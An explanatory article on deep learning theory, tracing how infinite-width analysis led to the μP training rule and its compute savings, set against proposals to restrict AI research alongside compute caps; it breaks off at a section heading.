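# Deep learning theory under restrictions on AI research

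## Why restrict AI research, and what is deep learning theory?

Deep learning theory is mathematical and physics-style work that explains or predicts how neural networks train and how well they generalise to new data. Neural networks are the models behind chatbots and most other current AI systems. A research restriction is a legal limit on doing, funding, teaching or publishing specified research. Some researchers who want governments to be able to halt the development of more powerful AI have proposed such restrictions alongside limits on computing power. It seems a restriction could leave theory alone, since most of it aims at understanding, but some of it has also made training cheaper, which the proposers want to prevent.

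### Training a neural network

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The new list goes to the next layer. Each number in the new list is the output of one unit. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers.

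Training is the search for good weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey by fourteen theorists, describe a training system by four components: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For a language model the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The simplest learning rule, gradient descent, repeats one step many times:

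θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, and ∇L for the gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. The rule moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets how far.

An engineer has to choose the learning rate η before training. Such a choice is called a hyperparameter. Other hyperparameters include the batch size (the number of training examples used in each step), the scale of the random initial weights, and the network's width and depth. A learning rate that is too small wastes computation, and one that is too large can make the loss grow uncontrollably. Engineers usually find a good value by trying several, which becomes very expensive when each trial means training a large model.

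Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common approximation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. For example, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used this approximation to compare 809 language models. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI.

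### Why a cap on compute loses its hold

Compute is the obvious thing to regulate because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty that starts with compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP.

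Such a cap limits how much arithmetic a training run can use, but not what the run can achieve. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today, and better methods divide that requirement by a factor r every year. After t years the requirement is 10²⁴/rᵗ, which falls to 10²² when rᵗ = 100, or t = ln 100 / ln r. If r is 3, that takes 4.6/1.1, or about 4.2 years. By then, a capability that today requires a prohibited training run could be reached with one that needs no permission.

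Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, sees two problems in this. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold on monitored clusters. More and more of the dangerous training would also fit on clusters too small to be worth monitoring, and if the trend continued until a single consumer graphics card was enough, controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible. He concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would likely need some restrictions on research.

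The cap itself would also do little to stop the research that lowers the requirement, because much of that research takes little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. That total is a tenth of the draft treaty's lower threshold. Scher argues that a durable halt has to cover compute, data and algorithms together, but leaves open which research to prohibit.

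People who favour a halt make these arguments. Whether the arguments hold for others depends more on the size of r than on the logic, which is simple.

### How fast the requirement falls

For some time the standard figure came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two text collections. It estimated that the compute needed for a set performance halved about every 8 months, or close to a factor of 3 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, the answer in the worked example ranges from 2.8 years to 7.8. The study covers only pre-training, the first phase of training on bulk text, and its data stop before the rise of models that reason at length before answering. It remains influential; for example, the *International AI Safety Report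 2026* (2026) relies on a 2024 study for its range of roughly 2 to 6× a year.

Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. It assumes that capability equals k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of the method. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within one family, since those share a method. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), about 6, each year. At that rate the drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² takes 2.6 years instead of 4.2. The estimate of k is weak because it rests on only three families of Meta's Llama models, and across them the yearly factor runs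 from 1, at which better methods would never weaken the cap, to 50.

The other estimate, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, is of how fast the minimum compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. This catch-up rate is the right quantity for judging a cap, because a cap is meant to keep known capabilities out of reach of small training runs. Scher fitted a line for each of several capability levels. The median slope was 16× a year and a weighted mean was about 60×. Rates for single levels ranged from about 2× to about 30,000×, and a commenter on the full text, posted on the online forum LessWrong, took that spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. Scher replied that he did not trust any exact figure either. For one level over the next year, the commenter expected a fall of around 13×, which Scher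 thought quite likely.

| Estimate | Central rate per year | Stated range | Years from 10²⁴ to 10²² at the central rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, data to 2023 | about 3× | 1.8–5.3× (from the halving times) | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | 2.6 |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20× | 2–200× | 1.5 |

Anson Ho, who led both studies in the table's first two rows, has since given an estimate between the later figures. In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50×, and cautions that his guess could easily change. The evidence doesn't support a figure much more precise than "several times a year".

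Mertens and colleagues find that the compute major developers needed to reach a fixed and rather modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, fell 50-fold within the period of their data. The same study attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, and finds that progress shared across the field was worth only 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024, or between 3 and 4× a year. This second result seems to favour a cap on compute alone, but it concerns which developers lead, not how much compute a given score requires.

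### What lies behind the gains

Researchers measure a single improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the improvement without adopting it. Switching from the LSTM, an older design for processing text, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models, had a gain of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP. An LSTM would have needed 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP of training to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP.

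The gain from that switch was larger in bigger runs, reaching 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. This complicates the forecasts above. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it extrapolates (measured in logarithms) to two changes whose value grows with compute: the move to the Transformer, and a later correction to the balance between model size and data. If this is right, much of the seemingly steady progress came from a few inventions that became more valuable as compute grew. Freezing compute would then also slow the fall in the requirement, and historical rates would exaggerate how fast a cap loses its effect. However, the experiments were small, stopping at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the result depends on extrapolating by five orders of magnitude.

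The other complication is that much of the improvement may come from better data. Epoch AI notes that ten-fold yearly gains would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which is nearly six years older but not that different in design, and suggests that most of the improvement came from data. Part of that is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the original training compute. A ban on research into algorithms would not stop these gains unless it also covered data.

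### The three strands of theory

Simon and colleagues want a theory that characterises the training process, the network's internal representations, its final weights and its performance. They admit that the field is far from having such a theory, and that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Three areas of the work matter most for a research restriction.

Infinite-width limits replace a real network with the simpler object it approaches as its layers become arbitrarily wide. In a wide enough layer no single unit matters, so theorists can study all the units together. Physicists similarly derive the ideal gas law from a calculation with infinitely many particles, and the law still describes a real volume of gas. Many theorists believe practical networks roughly approximate infinite ones, though nobody has proved this or even stated it precisely.

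A parameterization is a rule for how the initial weights, multipliers and learning rates change as a network grows. For the learning rate, it might take the form η = η₀ × widthᶜ. Engineers tune η₀ by experiment and take the exponent c from theory. With the right exponents, settings tuned on a small model are close to the best ones for a large model, so engineers can reuse them. This practice is called hyperparameter transfer. The best-known parameterization that allows it, the maximal update parameterization (μP), came from the study of infinitely wide networks.

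Researchers study scaling behaviour, which is how the loss falls as models, data and compute grow. Within one family of architectures, the loss follows a power law, which appears as a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Researchers don't know why the loss follows a power law or what determines the slope.

### Theorems, calculations, fits and recipes

Theorists produce several sorts of result, and a legal rule might treat them differently.

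A theorem is proved from stated assumptions. Take a network with one weight x and the loss ½λx², where λ measures how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is λx, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If λ is below 2/η, the weight shrinks towards zero, and if λ is above 2/η, it grows without limit. This is certain, but only for this kind of loss. In experiments on real networks, the curvature often rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value, and training does not diverge as the simple case would suggest.

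A heuristic calculation is a mathematical argument with steps that nobody has fully justified for the case at hand, so researchers have to confirm its result by experiment. One example treats the discrete steps of training on small batches as a continuous random motion. This approximation predicts that training follows nearly the same path if you double both the batch size and the learning rate and halve the number of training steps.

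A fitted regularity comes from measurement. A scaling law, for example, is usually a curve fitted to the results of many training runs. It can predict the loss of the next, larger run even if nobody knows why the curve has its shape, but it may fail outside the range of the data.

A training recipe is an instruction, such as "when you double the batch size, double the learning rate", that an engineer can follow without understanding why it works. Practitioners used this one as a rule of thumb, and theorists explained it with the random-motion calculation. Theorists then extended the calculation to adaptive optimisers, which adjust their own step sizes, and got a different recipe, to scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Here it takes only a line of algebra to get from the explanation to the recipe.

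Simon and colleagues hope that a mature theory will bring better performance at a fixed compute budget. This would be a compute-equivalent gain, which a research restriction exists to prevent. They also hope that the theory will help with safety and oversight, arguing that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. Since the same body of work is meant to produce both benefits, can a restriction exempt theory without also allowing the efficiency gains? And if legislators wanted such an exemption, how would officials decide whether a particular paper counts as theory?

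## How did the study of infinitely wide networks produce a training rule?

When engineers make a network 16 times wider and train it with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, they can keep training steady by dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by 16. The theorists who found this rule began by asking what a network becomes when its layers are infinitely wide, and whether it can still learn anything. The first main theorem appeared in June 2018 and the rule for Adam in March 2022.

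### Why theorists make the width infinite

A unit in a hidden layer adds up n numbers, one from each unit in the layer below, where n is the width. Before training, the weights are random, so the sum is random too, but its typical size is predictable and depends on whether the numbers average to zero. If they do, positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum's typical size grows in proportion to √n (the central limit theorem). Otherwise, the sum grows in proportion to n (the law of large numbers). With terms of size about 1, a sum over 256 units is about 16 when the terms mostly cancel and about 256 when they all have the same sign. Over 4,096 units, the sums are about 64 and 4,096. Most of the theory below consists of working out which case applies.

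Engineers already use the cancelling case when they choose initial weights. Suppose the inputs from the layer below have size about 1. If the weights also had size 1, each unit's sum would be about 64 at width 4,096, and the next layer would multiply that by about 64 again. If the weights instead have variance 1/n, where n is the width, each has a typical size of 1/√n and the sum is about 1 at every width.

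*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) traces this choice to Radford Neal's work in the 1990s on networks with random weights. Neal also showed that as the width of an untrained network with one hidden layer goes to infinity, its output over random draws of the weights becomes a Gaussian process. This is a random function whose values at any set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve. Other researchers later extended the result to deep networks. A Gaussian process is far simpler than a network. When its average is zero, as it is here, a single function called a kernel describes it completely. The kernel takes two inputs and returns a number for how closely the outputs on them are related. Theorists can calculate it layer by layer from a formula, without sampling any weights.

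All of this concerns untrained networks. Training changes each weight in a way that depends on the data and on the other weights, so it wasn't obvious that the simplicity would remain after training.

### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that it does, at least for one way of scaling the network. Consider one step of gradient descent on a single training example x′. The step moves each weight θₚ in proportion to ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ, where f is the network's output. The output on some other input x then changes by about

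Δf(x) ≈ −η · g · K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ

Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on x′. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on x′ changes the output on x.

In an ordinary network, K is random at the start and keeps changing as the weights change, so the formula holds only for one small step. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the initial K converges to a fixed function that depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its initial weights. They also proved that in this limit K stays constant throughout training.

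With a constant K, theorists can solve the whole of training on paper. For a squared-error loss the output follows a linear differential equation, and the error splits into independent components that each decay at their own rate:

eᵢ(t) = eᵢ(0) · e^(−λᵢt)

A component with λ = 1 falls to 5% of its starting value by time 3, while one with λ = 0.01 is still at 97%. Jacot and colleagues took this as a theoretical reason for early stopping, which means ending training before the network has fitted every detail of the data. In their experiments on points on a circle and images of handwritten digits, wide networks behaved much like the infinite-width limit.

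Statisticians call this procedure kernel regression. It predicts the output for a new input as a weighted combination of the training examples, with weights that come from a measure of similarity that does not adapt to the data. Keeping the measure fixed makes the mathematics easy, but it also makes the infinite-width limit unlike the networks people use.

A network's features are the outputs of its hidden units, and feature learning is the change in those outputs during training. Near the tangent kernel limit, the features barely change. One example is a network with one hidden layer of width n whose output is Σ vᵢxᵢ/√n, where xᵢ is the output of hidden unit i and vᵢ is its output weight. The gradient that reaches each hidden unit contains a factor of 1/√n, so one training step changes each xᵢ by an amount of order 1/√n. That is about 1/16 at width 256, 1/64 at width 4,096 and zero in the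 limit. The network's output still changes because the changes in xᵢ are aligned with the output weights, so their contributions add up. Each contribution is of order 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, and there are n of them, so the total is of order 1. In the limit, the network can therefore fit its training data while its features keep the values set by the random initial weights.

In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), Yang and Hu, both then at Microsoft, argued that this was a fatal weakness in the tangent kernel as a model of real networks. Engineers reuse the features a language model learns in pre-training for other tasks, but in the tangent kernel limit those features are no better than random ones. They illustrated this with Word2Vec, an early method that learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word. The embeddings of American cities and states were essentially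 random in the tangent kernel limit, but the cities and states fell into separate groups in a different infinite-width limit that permits feature learning.

### The mean-field limit

Several groups had meanwhile been studying another limit, for networks with one hidden layer. They divided the output by n instead of √n:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ vᵢ φ(uᵢx)

where φ is the unit's nonlinear function and uᵢ its input weight. They also multiplied the learning rate by n. The output is then an average over all the hidden units, and theorists follow how the distribution of the units shifts during training. The name "mean-field" comes from similar calculations in physics. Jacot and colleagues were already referring to recent progress on shallow networks of this kind in June 2018.

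Features do move in the mean-field limit. The gradient that reaches each hidden unit is smaller than before, of order 1/n, but the learning rate is n times larger. The two factors cancel, so each feature changes by an amount that doesn't depend on width. Two networks with the same units and the same data can therefore behave differently, with frozen features in one and moving features in the other, because they use different powers of n.

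Mean-field limits were hard to extend to deeper networks. Researchers proposed several, but Yang and Hu point out that these did not use the random initial weights that practitioners use. Some assumed that the hidden weights in a network of width n had variance 1/n² instead of 1/n. A sum over n such weights shrinks towards zero as the network widens, so hardly any signal gets through and the network stays stuck at its starting point.

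### Sorting the possible limits

By 2020 theorists knew of two infinite-width limits, one in which networks learn features and one in which they do not, but they did not know how many others there might be. Greg Yang had been building a general method for such questions in a series of papers called *Tensor Programs*. To use it, a researcher writes a network's computation as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions applied to each entry of a vector. A "master theorem" then gives the distribution of the entries of every vector as the width grows. This works because the entries of a wide layer behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution, even during training.

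*Tensor Programs I* (2019) used the method to show that untrained networks of any standard architecture become Gaussian processes. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) applied it to the tangent kernel, and *Tensor Programs III* (2020) covered how random weight matrices act on vectors that depend on those same matrices. Yang and Hu's paper is the fourth in the series. They applied the method to every step of training instead of only the first, and wrote that feature learning had been the series' original motivation.

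They described each way of scaling a network by three sets of exponents, and called it an abc-parametrization:

- The weight that the network uses is W = n^(−a) · w, where w is the number that training adjusts. The factor n^(−a) is the multiplier.
- Each w starts as a random number with variance n^(−2b).
- The learning rate is η · n^(−c), where η doesn't depend on width.

The exponents a and b can differ from layer to layer, while c is the same for all. Different exponents can describe the same training run, because raising every a by some amount, lowering every b by the same amount and lowering c by twice that amount leaves the network's output identical at every step. Some of the schemes researchers had been using were therefore equivalent despite looking different, while others were not equivalent even though they looked alike.

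| Scheme | a | b | c | Change in features | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the learning rate cut to keep it stable | 0 | 0 for input, ½ elsewhere | 1 | shrinks as 1/√n | kernel |
| Neural tangent | 0 for input, ½ elsewhere | 0 | 0 | shrinks as 1/√n | kernel |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0 for input, 1 for output | 0 | −1 | independent of n | feature learning |
| μP | −½ for input, 0 for hidden, ½ for output | ½ | 0 | independent of n | feature learning |

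Yang and Hu call a scheme stable if nothing in the network grows without bound as the width increases, and trivial if the output never changes in the limit. Their central theorem is that every stable, non-trivial scheme has either a kernel limit or a feature-learning limit, but not both. The features change in proportion to n^(−r), where Yang and Hu calculate the exponent r from a, b and c. If r is negative, the change grows without bound as the width increases. If r is zero, the network learns features. For any positive r, the change shrinks to zero as the width grows, and training becomes the kernel regression that Jacot and colleagues described.

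In this classification, the scheme that most engineers were using cannot both train stably and learn features at infinite width. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, applies this standard scheme by default, setting a = 0 everywhere and not adjusting the learning rate for width. Yang and Hu worked through a simple case with two hidden layers and no nonlinearity, in which gradient descent trains only the middle matrix. The change in the output after one step contains the squared length of the hidden vector, which is a sum of n positive terms and so grows like n. The output therefore changes by order n^(1−c). With c = 0, the change is 16 times larger at width 4,096 than at width 256. To keep it bounded, the engineer has to divide the learning rate by n, which sets c to 1. The features then move only by 1/√n per step, and the network ends in a kernel limit. Finite networks under the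 standard scheme do learn features, but the theorem implies that they lose this ability as they get wider.

Yang and Hu fixed the scheme by first dividing the output by √n, which allows a learning rate that doesn't depend on width and lets the middle layers learn features. The first layer still barely changed during training, so they changed its multiplier and initial variance together, which makes its gradient larger without altering the untrained network. In the resulting scheme, called the maximal update parameterization (μP), the update to each layer's weights changes that layer's output by an amount independent of width. They proved that any stable scheme that does this for every layer is equivalent to μP. With one hidden layer, μP coincides with the mean-field limit.

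These proofs cover only fully connected networks with particular nonlinearities (tanh, or a smoothed version of the common ReLU function), trained by plain stochastic gradient descent for a number of steps that doesn't grow with width. Yang and Hu believed the results hold more widely. They gave exponents for other architectures, but didn't give the same proofs for them.

Their experiments were mostly meant to support the theory. They calculated the infinite-width μP network exactly for Word2Vec and for a task of recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. The infinite-width network beat the tangent kernel on both, and ordinary networks came closer to it as they got wider. In a further test on small colour images, which was more relevant to practice, the largest learning rate a network could tolerate fell as 1/n with width n under the standard scheme and stayed constant under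 μP.

### The rule for Adam

Language models are rarely trained with plain gradient descent. Adam, the more usual optimiser, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. The result is around 1 in size whether the gradient is large or tiny, so each weight moves by about η at every step. The exponents for plain gradient descent therefore no longer apply, and Yang, Hu, Babuschkin and colleagues (2022) derived new ones in *Tensor Programs V*.

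Their argument is easiest to follow for a single hidden unit i on the first step of training, with one training example. The unit receives n inputs xⱼ of size about 1. The gradient for the weight Wᵢⱼ is δᵢxⱼ, where δᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's sum. Adam's division removes the size of the gradient and leaves its sign:

ΔWᵢⱼ = −η · sign(δᵢ) · sign(xⱼ)

If the same example now passes through the network again, the unit's sum changes by

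Σⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ xⱼ = −η · sign(δᵢ) · Σⱼ |xⱼ|

which has a size of about ηn. Every weight has moved in the direction that matches its own input, so all n terms have the same sign and nothing cancels.

With η = 0.001, the change at width 256 is 0.001 × 256, or about 0.26, which is substantial but controlled for a sum that started at a size of about 1. At width 4,096, the same learning rate gives a change of 4.1, much larger than the original sum. Dividing η by 16, to 0.0000625, brings the change back to 0.26. If the moves had been unrelated to the inputs, most of their effects would have cancelled, and the change would have been only 0.016 at width 256 and 0.064 at width 4,096. The right correction would then have been to divide η by 4, so the exponent is 1 instead of ½ because the moves align with the inputs.

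Real training uses many examples and many steps, so the moves never match the next input perfectly, but the two generally stay correlated. A weaker correlation multiplies the change by a fraction that doesn't depend on width, so the learning rate still has to fall as 1/n.

The same counting gives the exponents for the other layers. In the input layer, the data determines how many terms each unit adds up (the vocabulary size, for example), so the learning rate can stay the same as the network widens. The output layer adds up n terms, so its learning rate has to fall as 1/n. Its initial weights must also be smaller than usual, because the features soon move in directions that match the output weights, and terms that cancelled before training no longer do.

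Attention, the part of a Transformer that compares tokens (words or parts of words) with one another, needs a separate correction. For every token, the network computes a query and a key, each a list of d numbers. To score a pair of tokens, it multiplies one token's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Before training, queries and keys are unrelated and this sum grows like √d, so engineers normally divide it by √d. Training makes them correlated, and the sum then grows like d. If a query and a key match perfectly and their entries have size 1, the standard score is 64/8 = 8 when d is 64 and 256/16 = 16 when d is 256. Under μP, engineers divide by d instead, and the score is 1 in both cases.

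The table gives the scalings from *Tensor Programs V*. "Constant" means that the setting doesn't change with width. The last column shows what happens to each setting under μP when the width goes from 256 to 4,096. The attention entry applies when d grows by the same factor of 16.

| Setting | Standard practice | μP | Width 256 to 4,096 under μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights and biases: initial variance | constant | constant | unchanged |
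| Input weights and biases: Adam learning rate | constant | constant | unchanged |
| Input weights and biases: plain gradient descent | constant | n | × 16 |
| Hidden weights: initial variance | 1/n | 1/n | ÷ 16 |
| Hidden weights: Adam learning rate | constant | 1/n | ÷ 16 |
| Hidden weights: plain gradient descent | constant | constant | unchanged |
| Output weights: initial variance | 1/n | 1/n² | ÷ 256 |
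| Output weights: Adam learning rate | constant | 1/n | ÷ 16 |
| Output weights: plain gradient descent | constant | 1/n | ÷ 16 |
| Attention score: multiplier | 1/√d | 1/d | ÷ 16 |

For plain gradient descent, these entries differ from the a, b and c that Yang and Hu gave in 2020, but they describe the same scheme. This version gives each layer its own learning rate instead of using multipliers on the weights.

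*Tensor Programs V* explains why lowering a single learning rate for the whole network can't replace the table. In a Transformer under the standard scheme, one step of Adam changed the outputs and attention scores more as width grew, but changed the word embeddings by the same amount at every width. A learning rate low enough to control the outputs is therefore too low for the embeddings. At 16 times the width, for example, dividing the rate by 16 everywhere would make the embeddings change a sixteenth as fast as before.

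To use the rule, the engineer picks a base width n₀ at which μP and the standard scheme are identical, and sets the hidden-layer learning rate to η · n₀/n. Yang and his co-authors also released a PyTorch package that implements the method and requires no knowledge of kernels or limits.

### What the theory had not proved

The exponents ensure that a training step has a comparable effect at every width. Hyperparameter transfer also requires the best learning rate to stay the same as the width grows. *Tensor Programs V* offers an analogy and experiments to support the claim that it does.

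As a toy analogy, suppose you want to choose a number c that minimises the average of some function f(c · (x₁ + … + xₙ)), where the x's are random with mean zero and variance 1. The sum has a size of about √n, so you can write c as α/√n and look for the best α. As n grows, the curve of the average against α settles into a fixed shape, and its lowest point settles too. If the best α is 1, the best c is 1/16 when n is 256 and 1/64 when n is 4,096. Copying the best c from the small problem to the large one therefore gives a value four times too big, but the best α can be copied safely. Yang and his co-authors argue that a learning rate behaves like α under μP and like c under the standard scheme.

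The central limit theorem settles the toy problem, but the loss of a deep network after thousands of steps is a much more complicated function, and nobody had shown that its lowest point converges to a usable value. An appendix to *Tensor Programs V* describes transfer as theoretically guaranteed for sufficiently wide networks, but its argument is mostly by elimination. Under every stable scheme other than μP, the infinitely wide network either learns no features or has some layers stuck at their initial weights, so that the learning rate for those layers has no effect. The best settings for such a network are therefore a poor guide to those for a real one. This rules out the alternatives but doesn't prove that μP works. According to Hayou, no rigorous proof of transfer existed before his own, which covers only networks without nonlinearities.

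A proof that the best learning rate converges would also not explain why transfer is useful. Transfer helps only if the best learning rate converges much faster than the loss as width grows. The small network has to be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, but its loss must not have settled, or there would be no reason to train the large network. *Tensor Programs V* presents this as a theoretical puzzle and leaves it to future work, although the experiments show that suitable widths exist.

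The derivation also assumes that the width is much larger than the number of training steps, whereas in practice the number of steps is usually larger. In one of the experiments, the small models used for tuning trained for 100,000 steps each. The rule still worked, which is evidence that the assumption is stricter than necessary. Yang and his co-authors relied on experiments alone for changes in depth, batch size and length of training, and they did not expect settings that mainly prevent overfitting to transfer.

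### How long it took

The exponents for Adam were first calculated heuristically. *Tensor Programs V* describes the reasoning about Adam as new and defers a formal version to a later paper. That paper, *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), covers adaptive optimisers in general and extends the infinite-width limits to any architecture.

| Date | Work | What it added | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Jacot and colleagues | At infinite width, training is kernel regression | theorem |
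| 2019–2020 | *Tensor Programs I* to *III* | A method for calculating such limits for any architecture | theorem |
| November 2020 | Yang and Hu | The split between kernel and feature-learning limits; μP for plain gradient descent | theorem |
| March 2022 | *Tensor Programs V* | Exponents for Adam, a tuning procedure and a software package | heuristic calculation and recipe |
| August 2023 | *Tensor Programs IVb* | Formal treatment of Adam and similar optimisers | theorem |

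Getting from the tangent kernel to the rule for Adam took 45 months, and only the last 16 came after the discovery of μP. Even 16 months is probably an overestimate, because it counts to March 2022, when the full paper was posted online. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) cites a conference version of *Tensor Programs V* in the 2021 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the practical work was largely complete about a year after the theorem.

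For most of those 45 months, the papers contained little that engineers could use to save computation. Jacot and colleagues did relate learning rate to width, but only in a note on their experiments, which said that a learning rate of 1.0 in their scheme behaved like one of 0.01 in an ordinary network of width 100. Deriving the training rule from the existing theory took about a page of algebra. Yang and Hu, who had proved the theorem about μP, also led the paper that derived the rule. Engineers could install the package 17 months before the formal treatment of Adam appeared.

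## How much has that rule saved in practice, and where does it fail?

In 2022 researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI used μP to choose the training settings for a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights. Their search took about 7% of the compute needed to train that model once. The saving on tuning is well documented, but how much μP improves the finished model is less clear. The rule also covers only width, so researchers have needed further rules for depth, batch size and length of training, with less help from theory. In January 2026 a group in Shanghai got better results on large models with a formula fitted to experiments.

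### Tuning a small model instead of a large one

*Tensor Programs V* gives the procedure the name μTransfer. An engineer who follows it takes these steps:

1. Set up the large model in μP, so that its initial weights, multipliers and learning rates follow the rules for width.
2. Build a much narrower copy, called the proxy, and train it many times with different settings.
3. Take the settings that gave the lowest loss and rescale them for the large width.
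4. Train the large model once.

The software package does the rescaling automatically, so in practice the engineer copies the numbers across.

The method works for the learning rate and its schedule, momentum, the scale of the initial weights and the multipliers. It does not work well for settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout (switching off random units during training), because the right amount depends on how much data there is. The proxy also can't be too small. In tests on small Transformers, settings generally transferred if the proxy had a width of at least 256, 4 layers, batches of 32 and 5,000 training steps.

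Programming errors are common, so the package includes a test called a coordinate check. The engineer trains models of several widths for a few steps and measures how much each layer's outputs change. If the change grows or shrinks with width, something is wrong.

### The experiments of 2022

The most careful comparison in *Tensor Programs V* was on a small model that translates German into English. The researchers gave two methods the same compute for tuning. Direct tuning tried 5 random combinations of settings on the full model, which had 40 million weights. μTransfer tried 64 combinations on a proxy with 4 million weights and copied the best to the full model. They repeated each search 25 times and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The median score was 35.33 with μTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The methods differed more in reliability,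 with a 25th-percentile score of 35.27 for μTransfer and 33.62 for direct tuning. When the researchers copied settings from the proxy without μP, training diverged.

The next target was BERT-large, a 2018 language model with 350 million weights. The proxy had 13 million weights, and each trial ran for a tenth of the usual number of steps, so a trial used about 1/220 of the compute of a full training run. The researchers ran 256 trials, which together used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. The resulting model had a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. The same search provided the settings for the smaller BERT-base, whose test loss fell from 1.995 to 1.970.

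For GPT-3 the proxy had 40 million weights, 168 times fewer than the target. The researchers ran 350 trials on 4 billion tokens each and 117 trials on 16 billion tokens each, and then trained the target on 300 billion tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the cost of the search relative to the final run was

40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

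which the paper rounds up to 7%. About a fifth of the trials diverged. Each of those failures was cheap on the proxy but would have been very expensive on the full model.

| Target model | Proxy | Trials | Cost of the search | Baseline | With μTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 40M weights | 4M | 64 | same as 5 trials on the target | BLEU 35.00 (median of direct tuning) | BLEU 35.33 (median) |
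| Translation, 211M weights | 15M | 64 | same as 3 trials on the target | BLEU 26.40 (published settings) | BLEU 26.34 (median) |
| BERT-large, 350M weights | 13M | 256 | about 1 full training run | loss 1.731 | loss 1.683 |
| GPT-3, 6.7B weights | 40M | 467 | 7% of a full training run | loss 2.03 | loss 1.98 |

The relative cost of tuning falls as the target grows, because the proxy can stay the same size.

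### What the saving amounts to

Suppose a developer would otherwise have tuned the GPT-3 model directly, with 20 full training runs. One run takes about 6 × 6.7 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, so the sweep takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. With μTransfer, the search and the final run together take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 95% less.

Few developers would have run such a sweep, and *Tensor Programs V* describes direct tuning at this scale as infeasible. The realistic alternative was to guess the settings from experience with smaller models and train once. Compared with that, μTransfer uses 7% more compute, which is worthwhile only if the final model is better.

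The experiment would also have been hard to stop with a cap on compute. None of the 467 trials used more than about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and together they used about 8 × 10²⁰. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the final run, at just over 10²² FLOP, would have needed approval, but the trials would not have.

### Does μP make better models?

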